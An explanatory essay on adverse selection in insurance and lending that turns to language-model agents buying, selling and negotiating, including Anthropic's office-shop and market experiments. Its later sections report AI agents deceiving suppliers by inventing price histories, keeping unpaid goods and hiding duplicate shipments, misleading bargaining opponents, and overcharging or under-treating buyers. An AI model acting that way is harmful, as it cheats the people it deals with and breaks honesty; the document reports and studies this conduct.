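In an invented example of their argument, everyone has $100,000 and might lose $64,000 of it. The chance of losing it is 20% for half the customers and 10% for the rest. All of them dislike risk equally, and the figures below assume that they value money by its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion. Full cover costs an insurer $12,800 on average for a high-risk customer and $6,400 for a low-risk one, so an insurer that can't tell them apart breaks even by charging everyone $9,600.

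That shared price can't last, because a rival can offer a policy that pays only $50,000 after a loss and charge $7,500 for it. Low-risk customers prefer the rival's policy, while high-risk customers keep their full cover because they are more likely to need it. The rival expects to pay out $5,000 per customer and make $2,500. The original insurer now collects $9,600 per policy, but each policy costs it $12,800 on average.

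Rothschild and Stiglitz show that only a pair of policies can last. High-risk customers buy full cover at $12,800. Low-risk customers pay 10 cents per dollar of cover, which matches their own risk, but in this example they can buy only about $14,000 of cover, because high-risk customers would want the policy if it offered more at that rate. Low-risk customers therefore bear most of a loss themselves, and high-risk customers gain nothing from this because they still pay the full cost of their own risk.

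Even the pair of policies would be unstable if only 5% of customers were high-risk. Full cover for everyone would then cost an average of $6,720, and both groups would prefer it to the pair. An insurer could sell it for slightly more and make a profit. But a rival could then attract the low-risk customers with a smaller policy, as before, so no set of policies would be stable.

### Rivals with finer models

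An insurer can end up with the worst risks even if its customers know nothing about their own risk, provided a competitor knows more about it than the insurer does. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 a year to a class of drivers, half of whom cost it $800 a year and half $1,200, so it breaks even. A rival with a better model works out which drivers are which and offers the low-cost half $900. Those drivers only have to compare the two prices to see that they should switch, and once they all do, the insurer loses $200 a year on each remaining policy.

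The rival's model does not have to be perfect. If it classifies 80% of each group correctly and the rival offers $900 policies to the drivers classified as cheap to insure, those customers cost $880 on average and the rival makes $20 on each. The drivers who stay with the first insurer cost $1,120 on average, so that insurer loses $120 a policy.

Raising the price to $1,200 would stop the loss, but then the rival could charge the drivers who cost less to insure almost as much. A company with better information can charge low-risk customers more than they cost, unless another company can identify them too.

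#### Motor insurance in Rome

Italy is a good place to look for this kind of selection. Every driver there must have liability insurance, insurers may not refuse anyone, and the policies offer nearly identical cover. The official accident record, which every insurer can see, puts about 80% of policyholders in the best of 18 classes, so insurers have a strong reason to develop their own ratings.

*Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examines 124,428 policies that insurers sold to new customers in the province of Rome between 2013 and 2021. The records follow drivers from one insurer to another, so the researchers could estimate each driver's risk from several years of claims and compare it with the premium. Some companies' premiums tracked risk much more closely than others'. One accident in the previous five years, for instance, added €74 to the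 premium at one insurer and €181 at another.

The researchers then fitted a model of competition in which each insurer sees a noisy estimate of a driver's risk, as bidders do in a common-value auction. The two least precise insurers had errors 50–55% larger than the most precise one. Insurers with larger errors tended to have riskier customers, with a correlation of 0.78.

That is a strong relationship, but it rests on ten companies and a group of smaller ones, and imprecise ratings are not the only possible cause. One of the two least precise insurers paid out more than twice the market average in claims, but high-risk drivers seemed to like it for reasons other than price, such as its service. The less precise insurers also tended to have lower costs apart from claims, which may be how they can afford to serve riskier drivers.

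#### Wildfire cover in California

Home insurers in California have the same problem with wildfires. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed several companies' premiums from their regulatory filings and compared them with detailed estimates of each home's wildfire risk. State Farm had the most detailed pricing system, while Allstate and Nationwide sorted homes into a few risk bands.

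In low-risk bands, State Farm, Allstate and Nationwide all charged about the average expected wildfire loss plus a margin. In higher-risk bands, State Farm still did, but Allstate charged enough to cover roughly the 90th percentile of expected losses, and Nationwide charged even more. An insurer should charge these higher prices if it expects to win mainly the riskiest homes in each band, a problem Fowlie called the "winner's curse" in LAist's *There's another reason for high home insurance rates*.

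Insurers don't publish lists of their customers, so Boomhower and colleagues simulated which insurer would win each home if owners took the lower of two quotes. The homes that Allstate won from State Farm had expected wildfire losses about 50% higher than homes that looked identical to Allstate but went to State Farm. The simulation used the prices the companies actually quoted, so selection remained strong even after Allstate had raised its prices to allow for it. The true difference is probably smaller, because many owners don't bother to switch.

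If a regulator prevents an insurer from raising its prices far enough, the insurer may stop selling. In 2021 Allstate and Nationwide refused new policies to most homes with wildfire scores above 30, while State Farm accepted many more of them. The companies had similar credit ratings and claims records, which makes it less likely that the coarser insurers were simply more cautious or had higher capital costs.

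### Premiums that lag behind costs

Insurers set premiums from past claims, and many American states require approval before a company can change its premiums. When costs rise, some insurers therefore raise prices earlier than others, and their customers can switch to insurers that have not yet raised theirs.

In a hypothetical market, two insurers each have 1,000 customers, charge $1,000 a year and break even. Repairs then become more expensive, adding $300 to the annual cost of insuring half of each company's drivers and $100 to the cost of insuring the other half. The first insurer raises each driver's premium to match the added cost, while the second keeps charging $1,000 for a year. The first loses 300 of the customers facing a $300 increase and 100 of those facing a $100 increase to the second.

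| Source of the late insurer's loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Higher costs for its existing customers | $200,000 |
| 400 extra customers, if they had average costs | $80,000 |
| The newcomers' costs being above average | $20,000 |
| Total | $300,000 |

The $200,000 comes from the change in the market, and the late insurer would have lost it even if nobody had switched. The other $100,000 comes from customers' response to its out-of-date price. Most of that is due to the number of customers who switched to it, and only a fifth is due to their being unusually risky. An insurer that looked only for unusually risky customers would therefore miss most of the loss.

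#### American motor insurance after the pandemic

American motor insurers' losses in 2022 came mainly from a change in the market. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, published the combined ratios below in *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2023). A combined ratio is claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums, so an insurer with a ratio above 100% loses money before counting its investment income. Liability insurance pays for harm to others, and physical damage insurance pays for the customer's own car.

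| Type of cover | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 101.6% | 94.8% | 99.8% | 110.6% |
| Physical damage | 94.6% | 89.2% | 103.9% | 113.3% |

People drove much less in 2020, and insurers returned about $14 billion of premiums. Driving returned to normal in 2021, and accidents became more frequent and more expensive, so an insurer that based its 2021 prices on 2020 claims would have charged far too little. In 2022 repair costs rose 19% and parts 10%, while total liability premiums rose only 4.8%. Motor insurers lost $26.5 billion on underwriting that year, according to NAIC. Risk & Insurance's *Commercial Lines Underwriting Profits Overshadowed by Poor Personal Lines Results* puts the loss at $33.2 billion for 2022 and $16.9 billion for 2023. Claims took 79.8% of premiums in 2022, according to S&P Global, far more than in any of the previous 25 years.

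Selection between insurers can't explain most of an industry-wide loss. When an expensive driver changes insurer, the driver's claims move too, so the industry's total claims stay the same. Switching adds to the total loss only because the driver now pays a lower premium. The national figures don't show how much late insurers lost by attracting customers from early ones.

Higher prices took time to work. NAIC's mid-year report (2023) describes how insurers' results for individual customers were still getting worse in the first half of that year, despite substantial price increases. Premiums for physical damage cover rose 17.8% in 2023, according to the 2024 edition of NAIC's annual report, and 14.4% in 2024. By 2025, claims took 52.6% of those premiums, almost 30 percentage points less than in 2022, according to the 2026 edition. NAIC credits lower claims costs for the improvement, but two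 years of large price rises must have helped.

*Information Shocks and Competition in Insurance Markets* finds that motor insurers adjusted their pricing models proactively when customers' credit risk began to change in 2007. Regulation can keep a price out of date even when the insurer knows it is wrong. Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2026), in *How Insurance Regulation Moves Climate Risk Across State Lines*, found that after disasters in strictly regulated states, home insurers could not fully adjust their prices there and raised them in more lenient states instead. Premiums then reflect the risk less accurately in both kinds of state.

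#### Long-term care policies

In motor insurance a mistake shows up within a year or two, but in long-term care insurance it can take decades. These policies pay for nursing homes or help at home. Americans often buy them in their fifties or sixties and claim about twenty years later.

An insurer gains when a customer pays for years and then drops the policy without claiming, so it allows for this in the price. In the 1990s insurers commonly expected about 5% of customers to leave each year, but the real figure was closer to 1%. Ignoring deaths, 82% of customers remain after twenty years if 1% leave each year, compared with 36% if 5% do, so more than twice as many people might claim. Low interest rates also reduced what insurers earned on the premiums they had saved. In January 2018 General Electric announced a $6.2 billion charge, mostly for old long-term care policies that one of its subsidiaries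 had taken on from other insurers.

Most of the losses came from a bad forecast that affected all customers alike, but selection contributed. Finkelstein, McGarry and Sufi found in 2005 that people who dropped their policies were less likely to later enter a nursing home than people who kept them. An insurer that raises premiums on old policies to recover its losses may therefore drive away its lower-risk customers.

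### Lenders and the borrowers that others refused

A borrower needs only one lender to say yes. If each lender wrongly approves a bad borrower 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a bad borrower who applies to five lenders has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being refused by all of them, and so a 67% chance of getting a loan.

This changes the mix of loans. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 100 would not, and each lender approves 90% of the good borrowers. A lender makes $250 on a good loan and loses $5,000 on a bad one.

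| | One lender | Five lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers who get a loan | 810 | 900 |
| Bad borrowers who get a loan | 20 | 67 |
| Share of loans that go bad | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Average profit per loan | $123 | −$115 |

With five lenders, nearly all the good borrowers get a loan, but so do more than three times as many bad ones. The average loan now loses money, even though no lender has relaxed its standards and the economy hasn't changed.

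Charging a higher interest rate may not help. In Thorsten Broecker's 1990 model, banks test applicants independently and each borrower takes the cheapest loan offered. The most expensive bank then lends only to people whom all the others turned down. In the example above, all four of the other lenders would refuse 41 of the 100 bad borrowers but almost none of the good ones, so about 99% of the fifth lender's customers would be bad. Like a bidder in a common-value auction, a bank has to allow for what it can infer from its rivals' decisions.

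In 1998, Sherrill Shaffer looked for this effect among American banks and found that loan losses were higher in markets with more banks, and that new banks lost more than established ones. A new bank has no existing customers, so its applicants are likely to include people other banks have rejected. New banks may also lose more because they are inexperienced, so their losses are weaker evidence of a winner's curse than the higher losses in markets with more banks.

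The 67% figure holds only if the five lenders make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same credit score and made identical errors, a bad borrower would have a 20% chance of getting a loan, the same as with a single lender.

#### An algorithmic lender from 2021 to 2023

Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to approve personal loans, which banks and investors mostly fund. In 2021 it arranged about $11.8 billion of loans and made a profit of $135 million. In 2023 it arranged about $4.6 billion and lost $240 million.

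Government payments during the pandemic had helped people keep up with their debts, so recent repayment records looked unusually good. When the payments stopped and inflation rose, defaults exceeded Upstart's forecasts. Interest rates were also rising, and many investors stopped funding the loans. Upstart's own losses therefore came from lost business as well as bad predictions, and buyers of the loans bore much of the cost of those predictions.

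In 2023 Upstart began to publish an index of how much the economy was adding to defaults. It estimates the index from its own loans, which makes it hard to rule out adverse selection. If rivals had become better at attracting good borrowers, Upstart's remaining customers would have defaulted more often, and the index could have mistaken this for a weaker economy. A change in the economy is still the more natural explanation, because defaults rose at many other lenders too.

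### When people with more cover do not have more accidents

Selection by customers is less common than Rothschild and Stiglitz's model might suggest. Economists usually look for it with a correlation test. They predict how much cover each customer will buy and how much each will claim, using everything the insurer knows when it sets the price. They then check whether customers who bought more cover than predicted also claimed more than predicted, as should happen if customers are using private knowledge of their own risk.

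In 2000 Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié applied this test to young French drivers. Drivers who bought more than the compulsory liability cover had no more accidents than similar drivers who didn't. An earlier American study by Puelz and Snow had found a positive correlation, but Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse found none with similar data from a Canadian insurer and a more flexible statistical model. They concluded that the American result probably came from leaving out relevant variables.

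Alma Cohen reported the correlation in 2005 among experienced drivers in Israel but not among beginners, perhaps because people need a few years on the road to learn how well they drive. That might explain the French result. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, later found a positive correlation in French data using a more general version of the test. *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?* also reports one for liability cover and attributes almost all of it to adverse selection.

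A positive result needs that kind of further analysis because people may drive less carefully once they have more insurance, which economists call moral hazard. This produces the same correlation even if customers knew nothing that the insurer didn't when they bought the policy.

Customers can also have private knowledge of their risk even when a study finds that the insured are no riskier than anyone else. In 2006 Finkelstein and McGarry looked at how likely older Americans thought they were to enter a nursing home. Those who gave higher chances were more likely to have long-term care insurance and more likely to enter a nursing home. But cautious people, such as those who always wore seat belts, were also more likely to buy the insurance and less likely to need it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people with insurance were no more likely than others to enter a nursing home. An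 insurer with this mix of customers loses nothing on average from their private knowledge, but it would start to lose money if a rival learned to identify the cautious ones and offered them a discount.

Many people also choose their cover badly. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* finds that 71% of policyholders who lost their homes in Colorado's Marshall Fire had too little insurance. Homeowners whose premiums didn't reflect their risks were no more likely to buy extra cover, which suggests they hadn't noticed the insurer's mistakes and weren't exploiting them.

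These findings are consistent with the results from Rome, because the correlation test compares people who choose different amounts of cover, whereas Italian drivers nearly all have the same cover and choose between companies. An insurer could pass the test and still attract the worst drivers in the city. The evidence on companies is also mixed. *Do Insurance Companies Possess an Informational Monopoly?* studied whether an Australian motor insurer kept its better customers because it knew more about them than its rivals did. Long-standing customers were lower risks, but mostly because of things any insurer could see, such as their age and claims history.

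### Better pricing software for some or for all

Insurers have been investing more in data and AI to select risks more accurately, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). Some are also buying better data from their customers. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) describes a large American insurer that lets drivers accept temporary tracking in return for a possible discount.

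Whether this makes selection worse depends on how evenly the improvement spreads. Cosconati and colleagues used their model of the Rome market to simulate three cases in which all insurers had equally precise information. In the first, every insurer could see each driver's true risk. In the second, a central bureau combined the insurers' estimates and shared the result. In the third, modelled on privacy rules, every insurer's ratings were as imprecise as the worst in the market. The table gives changes in consumer surplus, a measure in euros of how well off customers are after paying.

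| Simulated market | Average premium | Change for low-risk drivers | Change for high-risk drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | €461 | – | – |
| All insurers see true risk | €343 | +€631 | −€447 |
| Shared estimates from a bureau | €362 | +€374 | −€203 |
| All ratings as imprecise as the worst | €442 | −€3 | +€42 |

These are simulations based on data that end in 2021. The researchers treated each insurer's rating method as a black box, so their results are about how accurate the ratings are, not whether machine learning produced them.

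Sharing good estimates lowers the average premium by 22%, because insurers then have to compete for the best drivers. High-risk drivers lose from this, since every company now recognises them. Making all the ratings equally poor still lowers the average premium by 4%. By these estimates, the danger for an insurer is having a worse model than its rivals, which can happen even if its own model doesn't change.

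## Language-model agents that buy, sell and negotiate

A language-model agent is an AI system built on a large language model that takes actions such as buying, selling or negotiating. It may have to price a snowboard, a gold bar and 400 pounds of onions in the same week, whereas an insurer's pricing model values one kind of product and the insurer's staff can refit it when new claims arrive. The agent relies on general knowledge from its training, what it finds on the web and what the other side tells it.

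### What agents may do with users' money

Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. It "books, buys and negotiates" for its user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). Later that month Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, agreed to let Muse use its checkout, according to Albu's *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026). A user can ask Muse to find a gift, close the app and leave it to compare the options. But GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method.

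OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work under a similar rule. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or something similar. The system is available first to American subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, OpenAI expects users to eventually leave purchases entirely to the agents, within limits on spending, categories or dates.

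Some businesses don't want AI agents buying from them. Amazon blocks Meta's Muse, and United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers also don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

An ordinary online shop sets the price and the agent accepts or declines it, so the agent has no standing offer for anyone to exploit. The goods may still have hidden defects, but OpenAI says buyers keep their card's usual protection in eligible disputes. An agent is more exposed when it sets prices itself, as it does when haggling or running a shop.

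### Adverse selection, persuasion and weak bargaining

Suppose an agent pays $300 for a second-hand laptop and its user later regrets the deal. The seller may have accepted $300 because they knew the battery was failing, which is adverse selection. Or the seller may have invented a rival buyer to make the agent raise its bid, which is persuasion. The agent may also have paid more simply because the seller asked, since training a language model to be helpful can make it too eager to please. Or the agent may have bargained poorly with a seller who would have taken $250. In that last case, the laptop may well be worth the $300 to the user, who still gains from the deal, but less than they could have.

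The remedies differ too. An agent that checks every claim and never gives in to pressure can still lose to adverse selection, because the owner of the faulty laptop only has to accept its offer. The agent has to bid lower because owners of faulty laptops are more likely to accept. Lower bids help little, though, if the agent raises them as soon as someone complains.

A counterparty can also cheat after the deal, as when a garage charges for a repair it never made. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes such hidden action, or moral hazard, from hidden information.

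### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that the company ran in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing the agent, and the shop lost money.

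Claudius's steepest loss came from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for such items without researching them, bought a large number of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Unresearched quotes can lose money even if their average is sensible. Suppose several kinds of cube each cost the shop $60 and sell for $70 elsewhere, and the agent guesses $50 for half of them and $80 for the rest. The average quote is $65, which would bring in a profit of $5 per cube if customers bought equally at both prices. But customers who know the going rate buy only the $50 cubes, and the shop loses $10 on each. These customers are using public information, since the agent could have found the same prices online.

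Hidden information doesn't explain the shop's other losses. Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, reducing prices it had already quoted and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, so listed prices had to be a third above cost just to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

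In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, Willison writes that his first worry on reading how the shop worked was gullibility. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, a sale that would have pleased the customer and made $85.

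#### Visible costs and compulsory checks

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed the stock records so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. It had also given Claudius a web browser for checking suppliers' prices and a way to collect payment before ordering.

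Anthropic also told Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The company counts this among its most effective changes.

These two safeguards prevent different mistakes. Seeing what it paid for goods stops an agent from selling them at a loss. The compulsory check matters more for special orders, where the agent quotes a price before it has bought the goods and so has no purchase cost to see.

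An item's purchase price is also a poor guide to its current value. Staff tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price to profit from the difference. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone succeeded. Suppose the shop had bought gold at $80 a gram, the market price had risen to $100, and the agent offered to sell at $90. If a customer accepted, the shop's records would show a profit of $10 a gram, but the customer would also gain $10 a gram. The quote would be a free option, like a market maker's out-of-date price. Anyone can look up the price of gold, so a customer could profit this way only because the agent hadn't checked it or had agreed too readily to sell below it.

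#### The onion contract

An engineer asked Claudius to agree immediately on a price for "a large amount of onions" to be bought in January. By then Claudius had a supervisor, another agent called Seymour Cash, which found a supplier charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed $0.65, the midpoint, for 400 pounds. The engineer would buy the onions directly. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

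If *P* is the price per pound in January, the shop's profit would have been

400 × ($0.65 − *P*).

The shop would have gained $60 if onions had cost $0.50 and lost $60 if they had cost $0.80. If the price had doubled to $1.30, it would have lost $260. The shop could never have gained more than $260, even if onions had become free, but its possible loss had no limit. It owned no onions to offset a price rise, and it charged nothing for taking the risk.

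The $0.65 was also a poor forecast of the January price, since it was based only on current prices. That left room for adverse selection, because someone who followed the onion harvest could have asked for the contract only when January prices looked likely to be higher. Nothing suggests that the engineer knew or cared about the harvest, but an agent that gave such contracts to anyone who asked would soon get requests from people who did.

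The terms Anthropic quotes had a more basic flaw, because they didn't specify whose price would count in January. If the engineer had bought the onions from an ordinary grocer at $1.20 a pound, the shop might have owed $220.

Another employee stopped the deal by pointing out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts, so the shop lost nothing. The episode is evidence of what the agents were willing to sign, but it doesn't measure how much an informed customer would have gained at the shop's expense.

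#### Why the supervisor helped little

Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash to set targets and reduce how much Claudius gave away. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Unlike discounts, these gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash approved nearly nine out of ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred.

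The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic blames this for their shared blind spots. A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, just as five lenders who use the same credit score are no better than one at spotting a bad borrower. In the onion case, the supervisor drew up the contract itself. The report attributes more of the improvement to procedures, and says the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

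It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic introduced them at overlapping times and also switched to better models. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were new to the shop, found ways to get free goods when Anthropic handed it over to them.

### What a training cutoff does to prices

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, so any prices it learned from that text are at least that old. An agent that bases its bids on those prices has the same problem as the house buyer with the out-of-date model, because sellers accept its offers most readily for goods that have since become cheaper.

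When an agent can search the web, how out of date its information is depends less on the age of the model than on the age of the particular figure it uses. Claudius had a working search tool throughout the first phase and used it well to find suppliers of unusual products, but it quoted prices for metal cubes without looking them up. When a model answers fluently from memory, its answer may not show that it skipped the search.

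A price can also go out of date after the agent has found it, for example when the agent copies a supplier's price into its notes and reuses it a month later. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to handle at once. An agent could easily record the age of each figure, which can't be worked out from the model's training cutoff alone.

Project Vend can't show how much harm Claudius's training cutoff did. Prices tended to rise once Claudius had to check them, so its unresearched quotes had probably been too low. Outdated knowledge of prices could cause that after a period of inflation, but so could eagerness to please customers. Comparing products would help distinguish these explanations. An agent with outdated knowledge should quote too little for products that have become more expensive and too much for those that have become cheaper, whereas an agent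 that is too eager to please should quote too little for both. Anthropic didn't report such a comparison.

An agent also can't learn from a search what only the counterparty knows. It can quickly look up what ten-year-old folding bikes usually sell for, but it has to ask the owner whether a particular bike's latch still works.

### Project Deal and the price of a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was an experiment in which agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and what they might like to buy. Each employee had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting them again. The goods included a folding bike with a faulty latch.

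Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People went on to exchange the goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The same belongings were on sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare the two models on identical items. An Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, or about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price. A folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices.

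These differences come from bargaining, or perhaps from Opus being better at finding willing partners, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible. They don't measure adverse selection, because a bike with a hidden fault has the same fault whichever model sells it. To detect adverse selection, Anthropic would have needed to check whether the goods turned out worse than the buyers' agents expected, and it doesn't report doing so. Sellers who must hand over their goods to colleagues in person also have good reason to be frank. In one all-Opus market, the agent selling the bike volunteered that the bike needed some work.

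People with weaker agents hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. This sample is too small to distinguish a mild preference for Opus from chance, so the fairness ratings are better evidence that the disadvantage was hard to see.

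This is a reason to be cautious about the approval screens that Muse and Dots use. Users can spot a purchase they don't want or an absurd price, but the screens don't show what a better negotiator would have paid.

#### When knowing more doesn't help

A negotiator who knows the other side's limits should get a better price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with five newer models, each bargaining against itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

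Economic theory predicts that the better informed agent will take most of the gain from the deal. The opposite happened with every model.

| Model | Share of the gain that an uninformed buyer took | Share that an uninformed seller took |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The uninformed agents made aggressive first offers, which in about two thirds of trials were beyond what the other side could accept. The informed agents started closer to the middle and conceded more. They often misled their opponents about their own limits but gained nothing by doing so.

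Despite the paper's title, none of the goods had a hidden fault. The buyer's maximum was always above the seller's minimum, so both sides gained from a deal at any price between the two. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore show that these models waste private information when they haggle over how to divide a gain. The owner of a faulty car needs much less skill to profit from private information, because they only have to accept a generous offer.

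The waste may also be temporary. When the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit from bargaining, it got better deals and became less honest.

### Sellers who diagnose the buyer's problem

Credence goods are services, such as car repair, for which the customer has to trust the seller about what is wrong and may never learn whether the work was necessary. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market for credence goods in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers.

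Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only a small problem, while a big treatment costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer receives 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and pays the seller either way. A buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. The sellers post their prices, and each buyer then picks a seller or stays out. The seller can tell which problem the buyer has and chooses the treatment after being picked.

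In one version, buyers can verify which treatment they received, so a seller can't charge for the big one after giving the small one. Buyers can then predict a selfish seller's behaviour from each treatment's markup (its price minus its cost). If the small treatment has the higher markup, a selfish seller will give it to everyone. The table shows the average prices that two groups of sellers set in markets that lasted one round.

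| Sellers' instructions | Price of small and big treatment | Markups | Buyer's expected payoff | Buyers who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated objective | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1, since the small treatment always pays better | All |
| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 3, if the seller is honest | None |

All the buyers accepted the cheaper offer, although half of them would have a problem that the seller had no incentive to fix. They would have done better on average by staying out of the market. None accepted the more expensive offer, although the seller would have earned just as much by being honest. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at the prices and ignored what the markups implied about the seller's incentives.

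The accepted offer is better evidence for this than the refusals, which were reasonable. Equal markups give a seller no reason either to cheat or to be honest, and cheating was widespread among these sellers anyway.

When the same agents met for 16 rounds, the sellers cut their prices and nearly all the buyers took part, even when they could not verify the treatment. Erlei and Meub compare the results with a 2011 laboratory experiment in which people played almost the same game. The profits below are averages per buyer per round.

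| Market without verification | Buyer's profit, anonymous sellers | Buyer's profit, identifiable sellers | Big problems that sellers under-treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.21 | 0.94 | 64–73% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 1.61 | 2.87 | 87–100% |
| GPT-5.1, sellers maximise own payoff | 2.50 | 0.87 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, sellers care only about fairness | 5.55 | 4.42 | 2–5% |

GPT-5.1 mostly did no worse as a buyer than people, because low prices made up for the cheating. The worrying exception was the market where sellers were selfish and buyers could recognise them from one round to the next. The buyers could have avoided sellers who had cheated them, or stayed out of the market and earned 1.6, but they kept buying and earned 0.87.

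The sellers' instructions made far more difference than anything the buyers did. Buyers can't write the instructions for a seller's agent, but a legal duty on sellers to solve the buyer's problem also worked. When Erlei and Meub imposed this duty in the one-round market, every buyer took part and had their problem solved, though selfish sellers still overcharged.

This is closer to moral hazard than to adverse selection. The seller learns what is wrong only after the buyer has committed, and it can't turn down unprofitable cases, so the offer doesn't attract a worse set of counterparties. But a buyer needs similar reasoning to guard against either problem, because in both cases it has to work out what the other side would gain at a given price. The language models that overbid in common-value auctions had a comparable weakness. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and later models may reason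 better about incentives.

### Newer models in a simulated business

The best models of late 2026 are much better at running a shop, at least in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a vending machine business to manage for a simulated year and scores it by its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model must choose stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average, and GPT-6 Sol into about $14,400. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between about $9,200 and $11,200.

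These agents no longer look easy to exploit. All three models that Andon Labs tested for that report in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Such tactics are persuasion or dishonesty, and a counterparty with its own price data and delivery records could catch many of them. It is harder to tell from these results whether the models can protect themselves from a supplier who simply knows more. The final balance combines purchasing, pricing, stock control and deceit, so a model could lose money to better informed suppliers all year and still finish well ahead by running the rest of the business efficiently.

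## Detecting that the market has changed

To look for signs that its model is out of date, an agent can examine the cases it receives, such as houses whose owners ask for an offer, and the results of its deals. The cases are available immediately but reveal little about prices. The results reveal much more, but an agent that buys houses has to wait months for them.

### What can change

A house-buying model links a house's features, such as size, age and location, to an outcome, such as its price or whether it has a serious fault. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of this relationship changes.

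In a covariate shift, the mix of homes changes, but each home is still worth what it would have been worth before. For example, a model trained mostly on suburban houses might start to receive requests from owners of city-centre flats.

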